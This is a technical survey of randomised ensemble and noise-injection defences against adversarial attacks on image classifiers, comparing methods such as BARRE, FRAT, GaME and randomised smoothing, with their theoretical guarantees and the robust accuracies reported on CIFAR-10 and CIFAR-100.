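The new measurements refute the gains reported for these mixtures, but not the theorems about mixtures. The experiments never met the assumptions of Pinot and colleagues' theorem, and the later condition for a strict advantage explains why this construction fails. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 pair with the ℓ∞ budget, h₁ has a risk of about 54% under PGD and h₂ has a risk of 100%. Mixing them could help only if the attacker needed different perturbations to fool h₁ and h₂ on more than 46% of all inputs. That is about 84% of the inputs on which h₁ is vulnerable, and such a high share is unlikely because adversarial examples transfer between networks.

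The requirement is much easier to meet when every member is robust on its own. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained eight ResNet-20 networks from different random starting weights, using the ℓ2 budget. Each network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 62%. The mixture's robust accuracy rose as they added members, even under ARC, but the full mixture of eight gained less than 3 points. They recommended that anyone proposing a new way to train mixtures compare it with this simple method.

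## Training a mixture: algorithms, obstacles and results

A defender training a mixture must choose the members' weights and the probability of drawing each member. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers published four main algorithms for one or both tasks. Of these, BARRE has been tested most thoroughly under an attack designed for randomised ensembles. Its mixtures are about 3 to 5 percentage points more robust than a single network of the same size.

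### Choosing probabilities for fixed members

The easier task is to find the best probabilities for a given set of networks. At each input, the mixture's risk is the largest of several expressions that are linear in the probabilities, one for each possible attack. The adversarial risk is therefore convex in the probabilities, and any local minimum is also a global one. Meunier and colleagues use this in an algorithm for L networks:

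1. Start with equal probabilities.
2. Ask an oracle, an assumed procedure for finding worst-case perturbations, for a nearly optimal attack on the current mixture.
3. Record each network's average loss on the attacked inputs.
4. Subtract a small multiple of each network's loss from its probability, then adjust the results so that they are valid probabilities again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and that each recorded loss is within δ of the network's loss under the best attack. After T rounds, the best mixture found so far has a risk within

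$$2\delta+2\sqrt{L/T}$$

of the lowest that these L networks allow. With four networks, the second term falls to 0.01 only after 160,000 rounds, each of which attacks the whole training set. Convergence may be much faster in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

A second version replaces the oracle with random sampling. For each input, it draws m random perturbations within the budget and computes a soft maximum of the mixture's losses ℓ₁, …, ℓ_m:

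$$\tau\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{\ell_j/\tau}\Big)$$

As τ shrinks, this approaches the largest of the sampled losses. The expression is smooth and convex in the probabilities, so standard methods minimise it quickly. But the bound on the sampling error contains the factor e^{1/τ}, which is about 22,000 for τ = 0.1. Since the error falls only as 1/√m, cancelling that factor takes nearly 500 million times as many samples.

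Meunier and colleagues tried both versions on points in the plane, with ten randomly generated linear classifiers. The best mixture had a lower adversarial risk than the best deterministic classifier once the budget exceeded 2. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, ran a similar test with twenty random linear classifiers, and both versions did much worse than a single adversarially trained linear classifier, because choosing the mixing probabilities well cannot make up for poor classifiers.

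### Training the members too

For image networks, Meunier and colleagues propose a heuristic that also trains the members. It attacks each batch of images with ten steps of PGD adapted to the current mixture, then usually updates the weights of one randomly chosen member on the attacked images. At regular intervals, it updates the mixture's probabilities instead. The convergence guarantee does not cover this method, because the risk is not convex in the weights of networks with hidden layers.

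On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, mixtures of two to four ResNet-18 networks were just over one percentage point more robust than a single network and no less accurate on clean pictures. For the final evaluation, Meunier and colleagues attacked the mixtures with an adapted version of AutoPGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size, using two losses. Unlike ARC, this attack does not go through the members in turn, so it may miss perturbations that fool only some of them. They also kept the better of two training runs and chose the epoch that performed best on the test pictures. They say the experiments took too much computation to allow precise conclusions.

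Xie and colleagues trained mixtures with the same method but did not reproduce the gain. On CIFAR-10, the mixtures had a robust accuracy of 47.3%, compared with 47.6% for a single network.

### FRAT

Xie and colleagues' own method is Fully Randomized Adversarial Training (FRAT). It keeps a small number of networks, each with a probability, and updates all of them in every round:

1. Attack each picture in the batch with PGD plus random noise. This approximates a random draw from the allowed perturbations that favours those with a high loss.
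2. Move each network's weights one gradient step to lower its loss on the attacked pictures.
3. Multiply each network's probability by exp(−η × its loss), then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

For example, if two networks start with equal probabilities and have losses of 1.0 and 1.2, step 3 with η = 1 changes their probabilities to about 0.55 and 0.45.

Xie and colleagues prove that a continuous-time version of FRAT approaches a mixed Nash equilibrium. They measure its distance from equilibrium by how much the two players could gain in total by changing their strategies. After time T, this is at most

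$$\frac{c_1+d\,\log(c_2T)}{\rho\,T}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,c_3^2\,T+\frac{c_4}{T}.$$

Here d is the number of weights in a network, ρ is the speed at which the probabilities change, γ is the speed at which the weights change, and the other letters are constants. The bound applies to a game with a smoothing term for the attacker, and that term adds a small, separate error.

If γ stays fixed, the middle term grows with T. Xie and colleagues therefore shrink γ in proportion to 1/T², which makes the whole bound fall roughly as 1/T. With γ this small, each network's weights move a total distance of at most order 1/T, so the networks hardly train. The proof works because it starts with infinitely many networks spread over all possible weights, and probability then shifts towards those that were already good. In practice, FRAT uses two to four networks that become robust only if their weights change,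 and the theorem does not cover that case.

The table gives accuracies in per cent from Xie and colleagues' tests. "Attacked" means under adapted AutoPGD with both losses.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.6 | 47.6 | 54.1 | 23.2 |
| Boosted Adversarial Training, 2 members | 80.6 | 45.0 | 52.5 | 22.5 |
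| Meunier and colleagues' heuristic, 4 members | 79.2 | 47.3 | 54.2 | 24.2 |
| FRAT, 2 members | 81.1 | 48.5 | 54.6 | 23.9 |
| FRAT, 4 members | 81.6 | 49.4 | 55.6 | 25.5 |

With four members, FRAT gains 1.8 points over the single network on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. These gains are uncertain because the attack is poorly suited to randomised ensembles. When Dbouk and Shanbhag switched from the averaged-loss attack to a version of ARC, the scores of their nine CIFAR-10 mixtures fell by 2 to 4 points. A better attack could shrink or erase FRAT's advantage. The advantage could also survive, because AutoPGD with two losses is already stronger than the averaged-loss attack and a better attack would lower the single network's score too.

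FRAT also reached the lowest worst-case loss in a test with linear classifiers on two-dimensional data. Mixing cannot explain this result, because a mixture of linear classifiers does no better than the best single one under the convex loss used in the test. FRAT must have found better weights than the adversarial training it was compared with.

### BARRE

Dbouk and Shanbhag's BARRE adds one member at a time:

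1. Train the first network with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Start the next member as a copy of the previous one.
3. Attack each batch with PGD on the whole mixture, including the new member, and update only the new member's weights.
4. Every ten epochs, recompute the probabilities.
5. Return to step 2 until the mixture has M members.

The method follows from the risk formula for two-member mixtures, which implies that training should lower both members' risks and raise the share of inputs at which the attacker can fool either member alone but not both at once. Including the new member in the attack prevents it from ending up defenceless, as happens to the second member in Boosted Adversarial Training.

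For up to three members, step 4 only compares a short list of candidate probabilities. For more, it uses a procedure much like Meunier and colleagues' oracle algorithm. The proven convergence rate of this procedure is very slow. For four members and ten rounds, as in the experiments, the bound allows an error of 74 percentage points even with the best step size. The weak guarantee did little harm on CIFAR-10, where BARRE's mixtures scored the same with equal probabilities as with the computed ones.

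Dbouk and Shanbhag evaluated all their classifiers with ARC. For mixtures, they made it go through the members in random order, which strengthened the attack when the members had equal probabilities. ARC suits randomised ensembles, but it can miss perturbations that fool several members together.

The next table gives robust accuracy in per cent with a budget of 8/255. In every column, each query runs only one network of the given type. The mixtures have four members for ResNet-18 and five for the other two network types. Zhang and colleagues designed the boosting method MRBoost for deterministic ensembles, but here the defender draws one member at random.

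| Data set and network | Single | Independent members | MRBoost members | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 41.99 | 45.77 | 46.66 | 47.35 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 46.22 | 49.57 | 48.91 | 49.91 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.72 | 51.43 | 51.82 | 52.13 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 17.69 | 19.65 | 21.04 | 21.11 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV1 | 23.45 | 25.74 | 25.95 | 27.53 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.15 | 26.73 | 25.65 | 26.93 |

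BARRE is 2.8 to 5.4 points more accurate than the single network on adversarial examples across all six settings, and is also more accurate on clean pictures. Most of the gain on adversarial examples comes from having several robust networks. Adversarially training the networks independently, from different starting weights, achieves 56% to 93% of BARRE's improvement.

The gain is also large relative to the computation per query. On both data sets, a BARRE mixture of five MobileNetV1 networks is more robust than a single ResNet-18, which needs about three and a half times as many operations per query. On CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100, a mixture of five ResNet-20 networks is more robust than a single MobileNetV1, which needs nearly four times as many operations.

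### Deterministic ensembles at equal computation

Dbouk and Shanbhag also compared BARRE with deterministic MRBoost ensembles, which average the scores of all their members. With four members of the same type, the two were almost equally robust. They differed by at most 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, and BARRE led by up to 0.4 points on CIFAR-100. With two or three members, the deterministic ensembles led by 0.2 to 0.9 points. The four-member deterministic ensembles were 0.6 to 2.2 points more accurate on clean images, but they needed four times as much computation per query.

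For a comparison at equal computation, the deterministic ensemble has to consist of smaller networks. Their CIFAR-10 results allow two such comparisons, with robust accuracy in per cent:

| Operations per query | Single network | Deterministic ensemble | Randomised ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 320 million | MobileNetV1: 46.2 | Four ResNet-20: 46.3 | Four MobileNetV1: 49.4 |
| 1.1 to 1.2 billion | ResNet-18: 48.7 | Four MobileNetV1: 49.4 | Four ResNet-18: 52.1 |

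At equal computation, the deterministic ensembles are hardly better than one larger network. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that anyone who wants robustness and efficiency might as well train the larger network. The randomised ensembles are about 3 points better than either, but they need the most storage because they keep four copies of the largest network in each row.

The mixtures remain far from the theoretical limit. For the five ResNet-20 members, whose risks range from 58% to 63%, the mixture's risk can be no lower than 63/5, or 12.6%, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 87.4%. Robust accuracy also cannot exceed clean accuracy, which lowers the ceiling to 76.3%. The mixture reaches 47.4%, 29 points below that ceiling. The gap between clean and robust accuracy is 30 points for MobileNetV1 and 31 for ResNet-18. Dbouk and Shanbhag concede that there is a "decent gap" between the theoretical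 limits and the robustness achieved in practice.

### GaME

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, use existing defences instead of training new members together. Their framework, GaME, has three steps:

1. Collect a finite set of defences and a finite set of attacks. Some attacks target one defence and others target several. One "attack" leaves the picture unaltered, so that accuracy on clean pictures counts too.
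2. Measure the accuracy of every defence under every attack and enter the results in a matrix.
3. Use linear programming to find the probabilities that make the lowest expected accuracy under any listed attack as high as possible.

A row of the matrix can also represent a vote among several defences. Solving the matrix game takes polynomial time, and the same calculation gives the attacker's best mixed strategy.

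On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, Rathbun and colleagues combined seven defences, including adversarially trained networks, random image transformations and spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses. The combination had a robust accuracy of 63%, compared with 45% for the best single defence. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the figures were 24.5% and 11%. The paper's headline gain of 37.3 points on CIFAR-10 is for a version that can reject a picture as adversarial. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 82.9%, down from 96.2% without rejection.

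These scores are the lowest under any single attack in the study. The strongest of these attacks on several defences blends their gradients and averages over random transformations. It suits randomised defences better than plain PGD does, but, like the averaged-loss attack, it can still produce a perturbation that fools few members.

A second weakness is that the matrix game makes the attacker use the same attack on every picture. Suppose one attack fools all the members on half the pictures and another fools them all on the other half. Each matrix entry is then 50% accuracy, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each picture reduces accuracy to zero. The default threat model allows the attacker to choose separately for each picture, so 63% is probably too high.

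The result also depends on perturbations not transferring between very different defences. Five of the seven defences each had a robust accuracy of 15% or less when attacked alone with the best attack against them. GaME's members range from a 164-layer ResNet to a large vision transformer, so it does not compare a mixture with a single network of the same depth and width.

### Obstacles to larger gains

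An exact attack on a mixture has to search for the most probable group of members that a single perturbation can fool. There are 31 possible groups for five members and over a billion for thirty. Gradient attacks avoid this search but can give misleading comparisons. For example, independently trained MobileNetV1 networks appear more robust than BARRE's under the averaged-loss attack, by 52.9% to 52.2%, but BARRE leads by 49.9% to 49.6% under ARC with a random order.

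Training a mixture against a better attack does not necessarily make it more robust. When Dbouk and Shanbhag trained a two-member mixture against ARC instead of PGD, its accuracy rose on clean test pictures but fell on attacked ones. Its robust accuracy was much higher on the training pictures. They suspect that what the network learns from ARC's perturbations does not carry over to new pictures.

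Members trained the same way tend to have the same weaknesses. In Meunier and colleagues' heuristic, all members learn from attacks on the same mixture, and little besides their starting weights and batch order makes them differ. In Xie and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, the mixture's robust accuracy was 47.3% whether it had two, three or four members. Ensembles of independently trained networks have a similar problem, as their small matching-penny gaps showed.

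Forcing the members to differ makes them individually weaker. In BARRE's ResNet-20 mixture, robust accuracy falls from 42.0% for the first member to 37.0% for the fifth, and with MobileNetV1 it falls from 46.2% to 38.3%. The fifth MobileNetV1 member from MRBoost reaches 33.4%. The best probabilities for that mixture exclude this member and raise the mixture's robust accuracy from 48.1% to 48.9%. A member this weak could still have helped if the perturbations that fooled it had differed from those that fooled the other four, so its weaknesses must have overlapped too much with theirs.

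The computation needed for training rises quickly with the number of members, because every step of an attack on the mixture needs a gradient from each of them. If each of M members also gets the usual number of epochs, training takes roughly M² times as long as for one network. Meunier and colleagues report factors of about four, eight and twelve for two, three and four members. FRAT updates all the members on the same attacked pictures, so its computation per round grows roughly in proportion to M. BARRE's computation grows as 1 + 2 + … + M, so five members need about 15 times as much as one network, compared with five times for independent training. All these methods need M times the storage of one network.

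The convergence theorems assume that the attack is exact or nearly so. Meunier and colleagues' guarantee has an error term of 2δ, where δ is the attack's error. For the independently trained ResNet-20 mixture, the averaged-loss attack underestimates the risk by at least 3.5 points. An algorithm that used this attack as its oracle could therefore end up with a risk 7 points above that of the best mixing probabilities, while mixing these networks gained only 3.8 points.

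### One network with a random seed as input

A defender can avoid storing M networks by training one network that takes a random seed as an extra input. In *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers*, von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) did this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each seed can make the network behave differently, so using a new seed for each query amounts to drawing a network from a mixture.

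A fully connected network that takes a random seed as extra input still fits the fixed-size comparison, apart from the added inputs. The first layer adds a weighted copy of the seed to its other terms, so fixing the seed is equivalent to changing that layer's biases. The members of the mixture therefore have the same depth and width and differ only in those biases. Changing them, unlike changing the output bias alone, can move the decision boundary in different directions in different places, so mixing can help.

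Ordinary training gives the network no reason to use the seed. For any fixed distribution of inputs, at least one value of the seed does as well on average as a random one. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore minimise

$$\Bigg(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}L(x_i,r_j)\Big)^{q}\Bigg)^{1/q},$$

where L(x_i, r_j) is the loss on input x_i with seed r_j. The inner sum averages over m seeds. If q = 1, the outer sum is an ordinary average over inputs, and as q grows, the result approaches the loss on the worst input.

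Suppose a deterministic network has losses of 0 and 1 on two inputs, while a randomised one has an expected loss of 0.6 on both. With q = 1, the deterministic network has the lower score, 0.5 against 0.6. With q = 2, its score rises to 0.71 while the randomised network's stays at 0.6, so training favours the randomised network.

Von Oswald and colleagues also prove that some randomised network does strictly better in the worst case if several settings of the weights and seed tie for the best worst-case loss and no single input is the worst for all of them. A mixture of optimal members has a strict advantage under a similar condition. Randomness cannot help if the network is large enough to handle every input without the seed.

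They tested the method on three tasks:

- **Recalling stored items:** the network's memory was too small for the whole list, so it had to choose what to keep. With q = 1 it ignored the seed, and at about q = 16 it began to keep different items for different seeds.
- **Colouring a ring of ten points with three colours:** neighbouring points needed different colours, but each point could see only its neighbours. Randomness gave a clear advantage for q above 3.
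- **Searching a small grid for treasure:** with a large enough q, the network explored in different orders for different seeds. Training with ten or more seeds gave nearly the best average result and good results on hard layouts.

In the first two tasks, a majority vote over many seeds was almost always right, even on hard inputs. But voting removes the saving in computation. Training with m seeds also takes roughly m times as much time and memory.

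None of these tests used adversarial images. In the theory, the adversary knows the network but not the seed, as under the hidden draw, and chooses among whole task inputs rather than small changes to an image. To apply the method to images, a defender would also have to find perturbations that work against many seeds at once, which is the same problem as attacking a mixture.

### Newer ensembles and the strongest single networks

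Researchers have continued to propose ensemble defences. Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues presented one at a security workshop in June 2026, and they list classifier randomisation among its topics in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026).

Some defences with similar names are not mixed strategies. *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) describes a "mixture of experts" with nine ResNet-18 networks and "randomized adversarial training", in which the strength of the training attacks is random. To classify a picture, the system runs all nine networks and combines their outputs with weights that depend on the picture, so the same picture always gets the same answer.

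The strongest single networks are far more robust than any of the BARRE or FRAT mixtures. The main public ranking, RobustBench, scores networks under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks in its CIFAR-10 ranking for a budget of 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024. A WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). An older copy of the ranking in *Initial Query*, a test question for language models, lists robust accuracies of 71.07% for the previous leader and 70.69% for the runner-up, so the network in first place in 2026 must score above 71%.

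BARRE's best mixture reaches 52.1% robust accuracy, about 19 points below the previous leader. The attacks differ, but network size and training data explain more of the gap. The top two networks in the older ranking are both versions of WideResNet-70-16, which is much deeper and wider than ResNet-18, and they trained on an extra 50 million synthetic images. These advantages put the previous leader 22 points above a single ResNet-18, while BARRE's mixing added 3.4 points. An operator who can run a larger network and train it on more data therefore has more to gain from doing so than from randomising over small networks.

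These scores do not show whether a mixture of WideResNet-70-16 networks would beat a single one, because the BARRE and FRAT experiments did not include networks of that size. RobustBench would not rank such a mixture either, because its rules, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, exclude randomised classifiers. The rules exclude them because many randomised defences make gradient-based attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust.

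## Defences that inject random noise

A noise-injection defence adds fresh random noise to one network's input, activations or weights at each query. It fits a comparison at fixed depth and width more closely than an ensemble, which stores several networks. Many of the gains reported for these defences shrank or disappeared once attackers took the noise into account. In most experiments, it is also unclear whether the remaining gain comes from randomness at query time or from training with noise.

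### One set of weights, infinitely many members

Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W and adds biases b. If the defender adds noise z to the input, the layer computes

$$W(x+z)+b = Wx+(b+Wz).$$

Adding a random vector to the input has the same effect as changing the first layer's biases. Noise in a hidden layer's activations likewise shifts the next layer's biases. Noise in the weights changes the weights directly, and dropping a hidden unit is the same as setting its outgoing weights to zero. In every case, the networks in the mixture have the same depth and width as the original network.

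The units of a convolutional network share biases across the image, but noise that varies from pixel to pixel shifts each unit by a different amount. The noisy copies therefore belong to a slightly larger class of networks, in which every unit has its own bias.

Input noise shifts the decision boundary without changing its shape, so the resulting mixture consists of shifted copies of one classifier. If the boundary is straight, the regions that the copies assign to a given class are nested, and the mixture cannot beat its best member. For example, suppose half the data lies at −1 with the label −1, the other half lies at 1 with the label +1, and the attacker can move each point by 1.5. A classifier with its threshold at 0 is always wrong under attack. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the error rate under attack to 69%, but the shifted copy with its threshold at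 0.6 has an error rate of 50%.

If the boundary is curved, the attacker may need different changes for different members, but the noise can also create weaknesses. Suppose inputs have two dimensions, and a network gives the right label everywhere within a distance of 1 from a picture and nowhere beyond it. An attacker who can move the picture by at most 0.9 cannot fool this network. If the defender shifts the input by 0.3 in a random direction, each member's boundary comes within 0.7 of the picture on one side, so an attacker who knows the direction always succeeds. An attacker who doesn't know it can fool at most 44% of the members with a single change, which is still worse for the defender than the 0% without noise.

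### How far an attack can shift the answers

If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, the original and altered pictures look much alike once noise is added. The rest of the network cannot make their distributions easier to tell apart. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019) used this principle, the data-processing inequality, to bound the effect of an attack in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*. Their result covers Gaussian noise and other distributions from the exponential family, added at any layer. The bound depends on how much the layers before the noise can magnify the attacker's change, but not on the layers after it.

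Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, gave a simpler bound for Gaussian input noise with standard deviation σ and an ℓ2 budget ε. Write R₀ for the noisy network's error rate on unaltered pictures and R_ε for its adversarial risk. Then

$$R_\varepsilon \;\le\; R_0+2\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1,$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The added term is the total variation distance between the two noise distributions, which is the most that the probability of any event can differ between them. The 2019 bound on accuracy also depended on how uncertain the network's answers were, which made it looser. For a network that gives one of two labels 90% of the time, it allows accuracy to fall by 28 points even if the attacker changes nothing.

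The next table applies the 2021 bound to the clean accuracies that Pinot and colleagues measured in 2019 for a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and accuracies are percentages.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Guaranteed at ε = 0.25 | Guaranteed at ε = 0.5 | Guaranteed at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 93.1 | 26.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 91.3 | 44.5 | 12.4 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 87.6 | 57.2 | 31.1 | 0 |
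| 0.50 | 82.4 | 62.7 | 44.1 | 14.1 |

More noise strengthens the guarantee but lowers clean accuracy. The last column corresponds to the ℓ2 budget of 128/255 that Dbouk and Shanbhag used for trained ensembles. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of about 3.5 on this scale, and the bound gives no guarantee at that size for any of these noise levels.

The bound limits the damage an attack can do to a noisy network, but it does not show whether that network does better than the best deterministic one. In the example with points at −1 and 1, the bound on the noisy classifier's risk is 71%, close to the true 69%, while a fixed threshold has a risk of 50%.

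### An equilibrium that does not need randomness

Pal and Vidal proved in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) that a noise defence and a one-step gradient attack can form a Nash equilibrium. Their game has two labels, and the attacker and the defender each add a vector of ℓ2 length at most ε to the picture. The attacker can choose a different vector for each picture, but the defender must use the same vector or random distribution for all pictures. The proof assumes that the decision boundary is flat within 2ε of each picture.

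With a flat boundary, the attacker's best move is to use the whole budget to move the input straight towards it. The defender's best response is to add the vector that makes the largest share of pictures safe. If several vectors tie, the defender draws one uniformly at random. Suppose the boundary is at 0, the budget is 1, and the data consists of a +1 point at 0.5 and a −1 point at −3. Adding 1 to every input moves the points to 1.5 and −2, and the attacker can no longer push either across the boundary.

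The attacker's best move is the same whichever vector the defender draws, so hiding the draw doesn't help the defender. Pal and Vidal point out that the defender can do equally well with one fixed vector, and their method for computing the defence searches for one. They tested the defence on pairs of classes, approximating each network's boundary as flat near each picture. Under the one-step attack, it raised average accuracy from 53.3% to 71.2% on MNIST and from 47.4% to 67.4% on FMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. A fixed vector only changes the first layer's biases, so a deterministic network of the same size could achieve the same gain.

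Pal and Vidal also conclude that a defender should fit the noise distribution to the classifier. The usual Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, including those where it does not help.

### Averaging over the noise

Two of the defences presented at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, randomise at each query. One randomly resizes and pads the image before classifying it. The other, stochastic activation pruning, randomly drops some of the network's activations. Both hinder plain projected gradient descent (PGD), because the attacker computes a gradient for one random draw and the defence classifies the image with another.

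Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that many defences only made adversarial examples harder to find with gradients. They circumvented seven of the nine defences they examined from that conference, including random resizing and activation pruning. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways in which a defence can obscure gradients:

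- It can use operations that have no correct gradient.
- It can make the gradient random.
- It can run a network so many times in sequence that the gradient explodes or vanishes.

Against random gradients, the attacker uses expectation over transformation (EoT). At each step of PGD, it draws the noise k times and averages the gradients:

$$g=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(\theta_j,\,x,\,y).$$

Here θ_j is the member produced by the j-th draw. As k grows, g approaches the gradient of the expected loss, so this is the averaged-loss attack for a mixture with infinitely many members.

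PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. If one pixel's gradient is normally distributed over the noise, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, a single draw has the right sign 54% of the time. The average of 80 draws has the right sign 81% of the time, and the average of 1,000 draws 99.9% of the time. More noise therefore slows the attack but does not remove the adversarial examples.

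All members are small variations on one set of weights, so their gradients are less likely to cancel than those in some trained ensembles. ARC is not an alternative here because it goes through the members one at a time, and there are infinitely many.

Pinot and colleagues used EoT with 80 draws per step in 2019. On CIFAR-10, their network with Gaussian noise of 0.5 scored 58.7% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 45.6% for an adversarially trained network. The budget was close to 8/255. However, several results suggest that the attack was too weak:

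- The network without noise or adversarial training still scored 38.4%. In a 2026 test at 8/255 described below, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.3%.
- With noise of 0.32, accuracy fell from 72.0% after 10 steps to 64.1% after 15 and 56.6% after 20, so more steps would probably have lowered it further.
- They acknowledge that averaging over many more draws would weaken their results.

On ImageNet, a network with noise of 0.1 scored only 6.1% under PGD, while an adversarially trained network scored 23.9%.

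### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing uses the same Gaussian noise but answers with the most common label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{k}\;P_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[h(x+z)=k\big].$$

Pinot and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that this classifier is deterministic. The probabilities are exact properties of the network h and the picture x, and random samples are needed only to estimate them. In practice, a vote over a limited number of copies is slightly random, and each answer requires one pass through the network per copy.

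According to Pinot and colleagues, the most common label in the vote cannot change if it leads the next by at least twice the total variation distance in the bound above. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the required lead is about 39 percentage points.

A certified accuracy for the majority vote over noisy copies of a picture is no evidence that a classifier answering from one noisy copy is robust. Suppose that 70% of the copies get the right label, 30% get a single wrong one, and the vote stays right under every allowed attack. A classifier that answers from one copy is still wrong 30% of the time without an attack and can be wrong nearly half the time under one. If only 40% of the copies get the right label and the rest agree on a wrong one, the vote is always wrong, while a classifier that answers from one copy is right 40% of the time.

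*Stochastic resonance* is another defence that averages, but it needs no random draws. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, shift the picture by every whole number of pixels up to a limit d in each direction. They run the network on each copy, undo the shifts in its internal features and average the results. This takes (2d + 1)² passes, which is 9 for shifts of up to one pixel and 49 for up to three.

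One defence averages several passes through an adversarially trained ResNet-18, each with a fixed shift, without changing the network's weights. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 46.4% to 55.2% when the attacker ignored the defence, and to 52.4% when the attacker had the gradients of every pass. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The gain of 6 points against the informed attacker comes from averaging, since the fixed shifts rule out random answers as an explanation and the unchanged weights rule out noise in training. Averaging requires many times as much computation per query as a single pass.

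### Purification with diffusion models

DiffPure and similar defences add noise to a picture, then clean it with a diffusion model. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's change, and the cleaning to restore the picture's content. Different random draws produce slightly different cleaned pictures, so these defences are also mixtures. However, they do not fit the comparison with a single network of the same depth and width, because each answer requires many passes through a second network.

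Such defences are especially difficult to test. The attacker has to average over the noise and compute gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps, where they can explode or vanish. Estimates of DiffPure's robustness have therefore changed a great deal. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, quote a robust accuracy of 71.3% on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, measured with the version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers. With a stronger attack at the same budget, Wang, Fu and colleagues found an average of 42.5%. The two evaluations may have used different images and classifiers, but a new defence that beats 71.3% under AutoAttack may still score below DiffPure's 42.5% under the stronger attack.

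The experiments with fixed noise do not settle how much of DiffPure's robustness comes from randomness, because Lucas and colleagues used a weak attack and Liu, Liu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

### Noise in training and noise at each query

Most noise-injection defences also train the network with noise. Pinot and colleagues explain that adding noise only at test time ruins accuracy, because the network has never seen noisy pictures. Training with noise can itself make a network more robust. For small Gaussian noise, the expected training loss is approximately

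$$\mathbb E_z\big[L(x+z)\big]\approx L(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The second term is large where the loss curves sharply upwards around a training image, so minimising the sum favours networks whose loss rises more gently. The network keeps this property when the defender switches the noise off.

An experimenter can separate the effect of noise during training from its effect at test time by training one network with noise and testing it both with and without noise, using a suitable attack each time. Neither the 2019 nor the 2021 paper by Pinot and colleagues reports this comparison. Their noisy networks differ from the ordinary ones both in how they were trained and in how they answer, so the results do not show what the random answers contribute.

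In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of noise during training alone. They lowered a graphics processor's voltage from 1.03 volts to between 0.81 and 0.84 while it trained small image networks, which caused occasional arithmetic errors, nearly all in the less significant digits. They paired each run with one at normal voltage that had the same random seed and starting weights. They tested all the networks at normal voltage, where their answers were deterministic.

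The networks trained at low voltage were more accurate under 100-step PGD for every architecture and data set tested, with or without adversarial training. The gain was smaller for MobileNetV3, the largest of the three architectures. These networks always give the same output for a given input, so mixing cannot explain the gain. The evidence is limited to small networks and one kind of attack. Tiny arithmetic differences can also make two training runs diverge, so measuring the average effect reliably would require many pairs of runs.

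Habibi and colleagues give some evidence about switching the randomness off. Their network is made of artificial oscillators, units whose states are vectors of length 1 that rotate and influence one another over several steps. By default, the oscillators start each query in random states. They trained the network without adversarial examples, first to predict one altered view of a picture from another and then with ordinary training on labels. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 86.8% on clean pictures and 76.6% under the randomised version of AutoAttack, which averaged over 20 draws.

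They checked this figure with other attacks at the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Robust accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Square Attack, which uses scores but no gradients | 81.8 |
| AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, 20 draws | 76.6 |
| PGD with 100 steps, 5 draws | 76.1 |
| PGD on a separate ResNet-50, transferred to this network | 70.6 |

An attacker who knows the network can also use adversarial examples transferred from another network, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 70.6%. The direct attacks must have missed many adversarial examples, and Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may lower the accuracy further.

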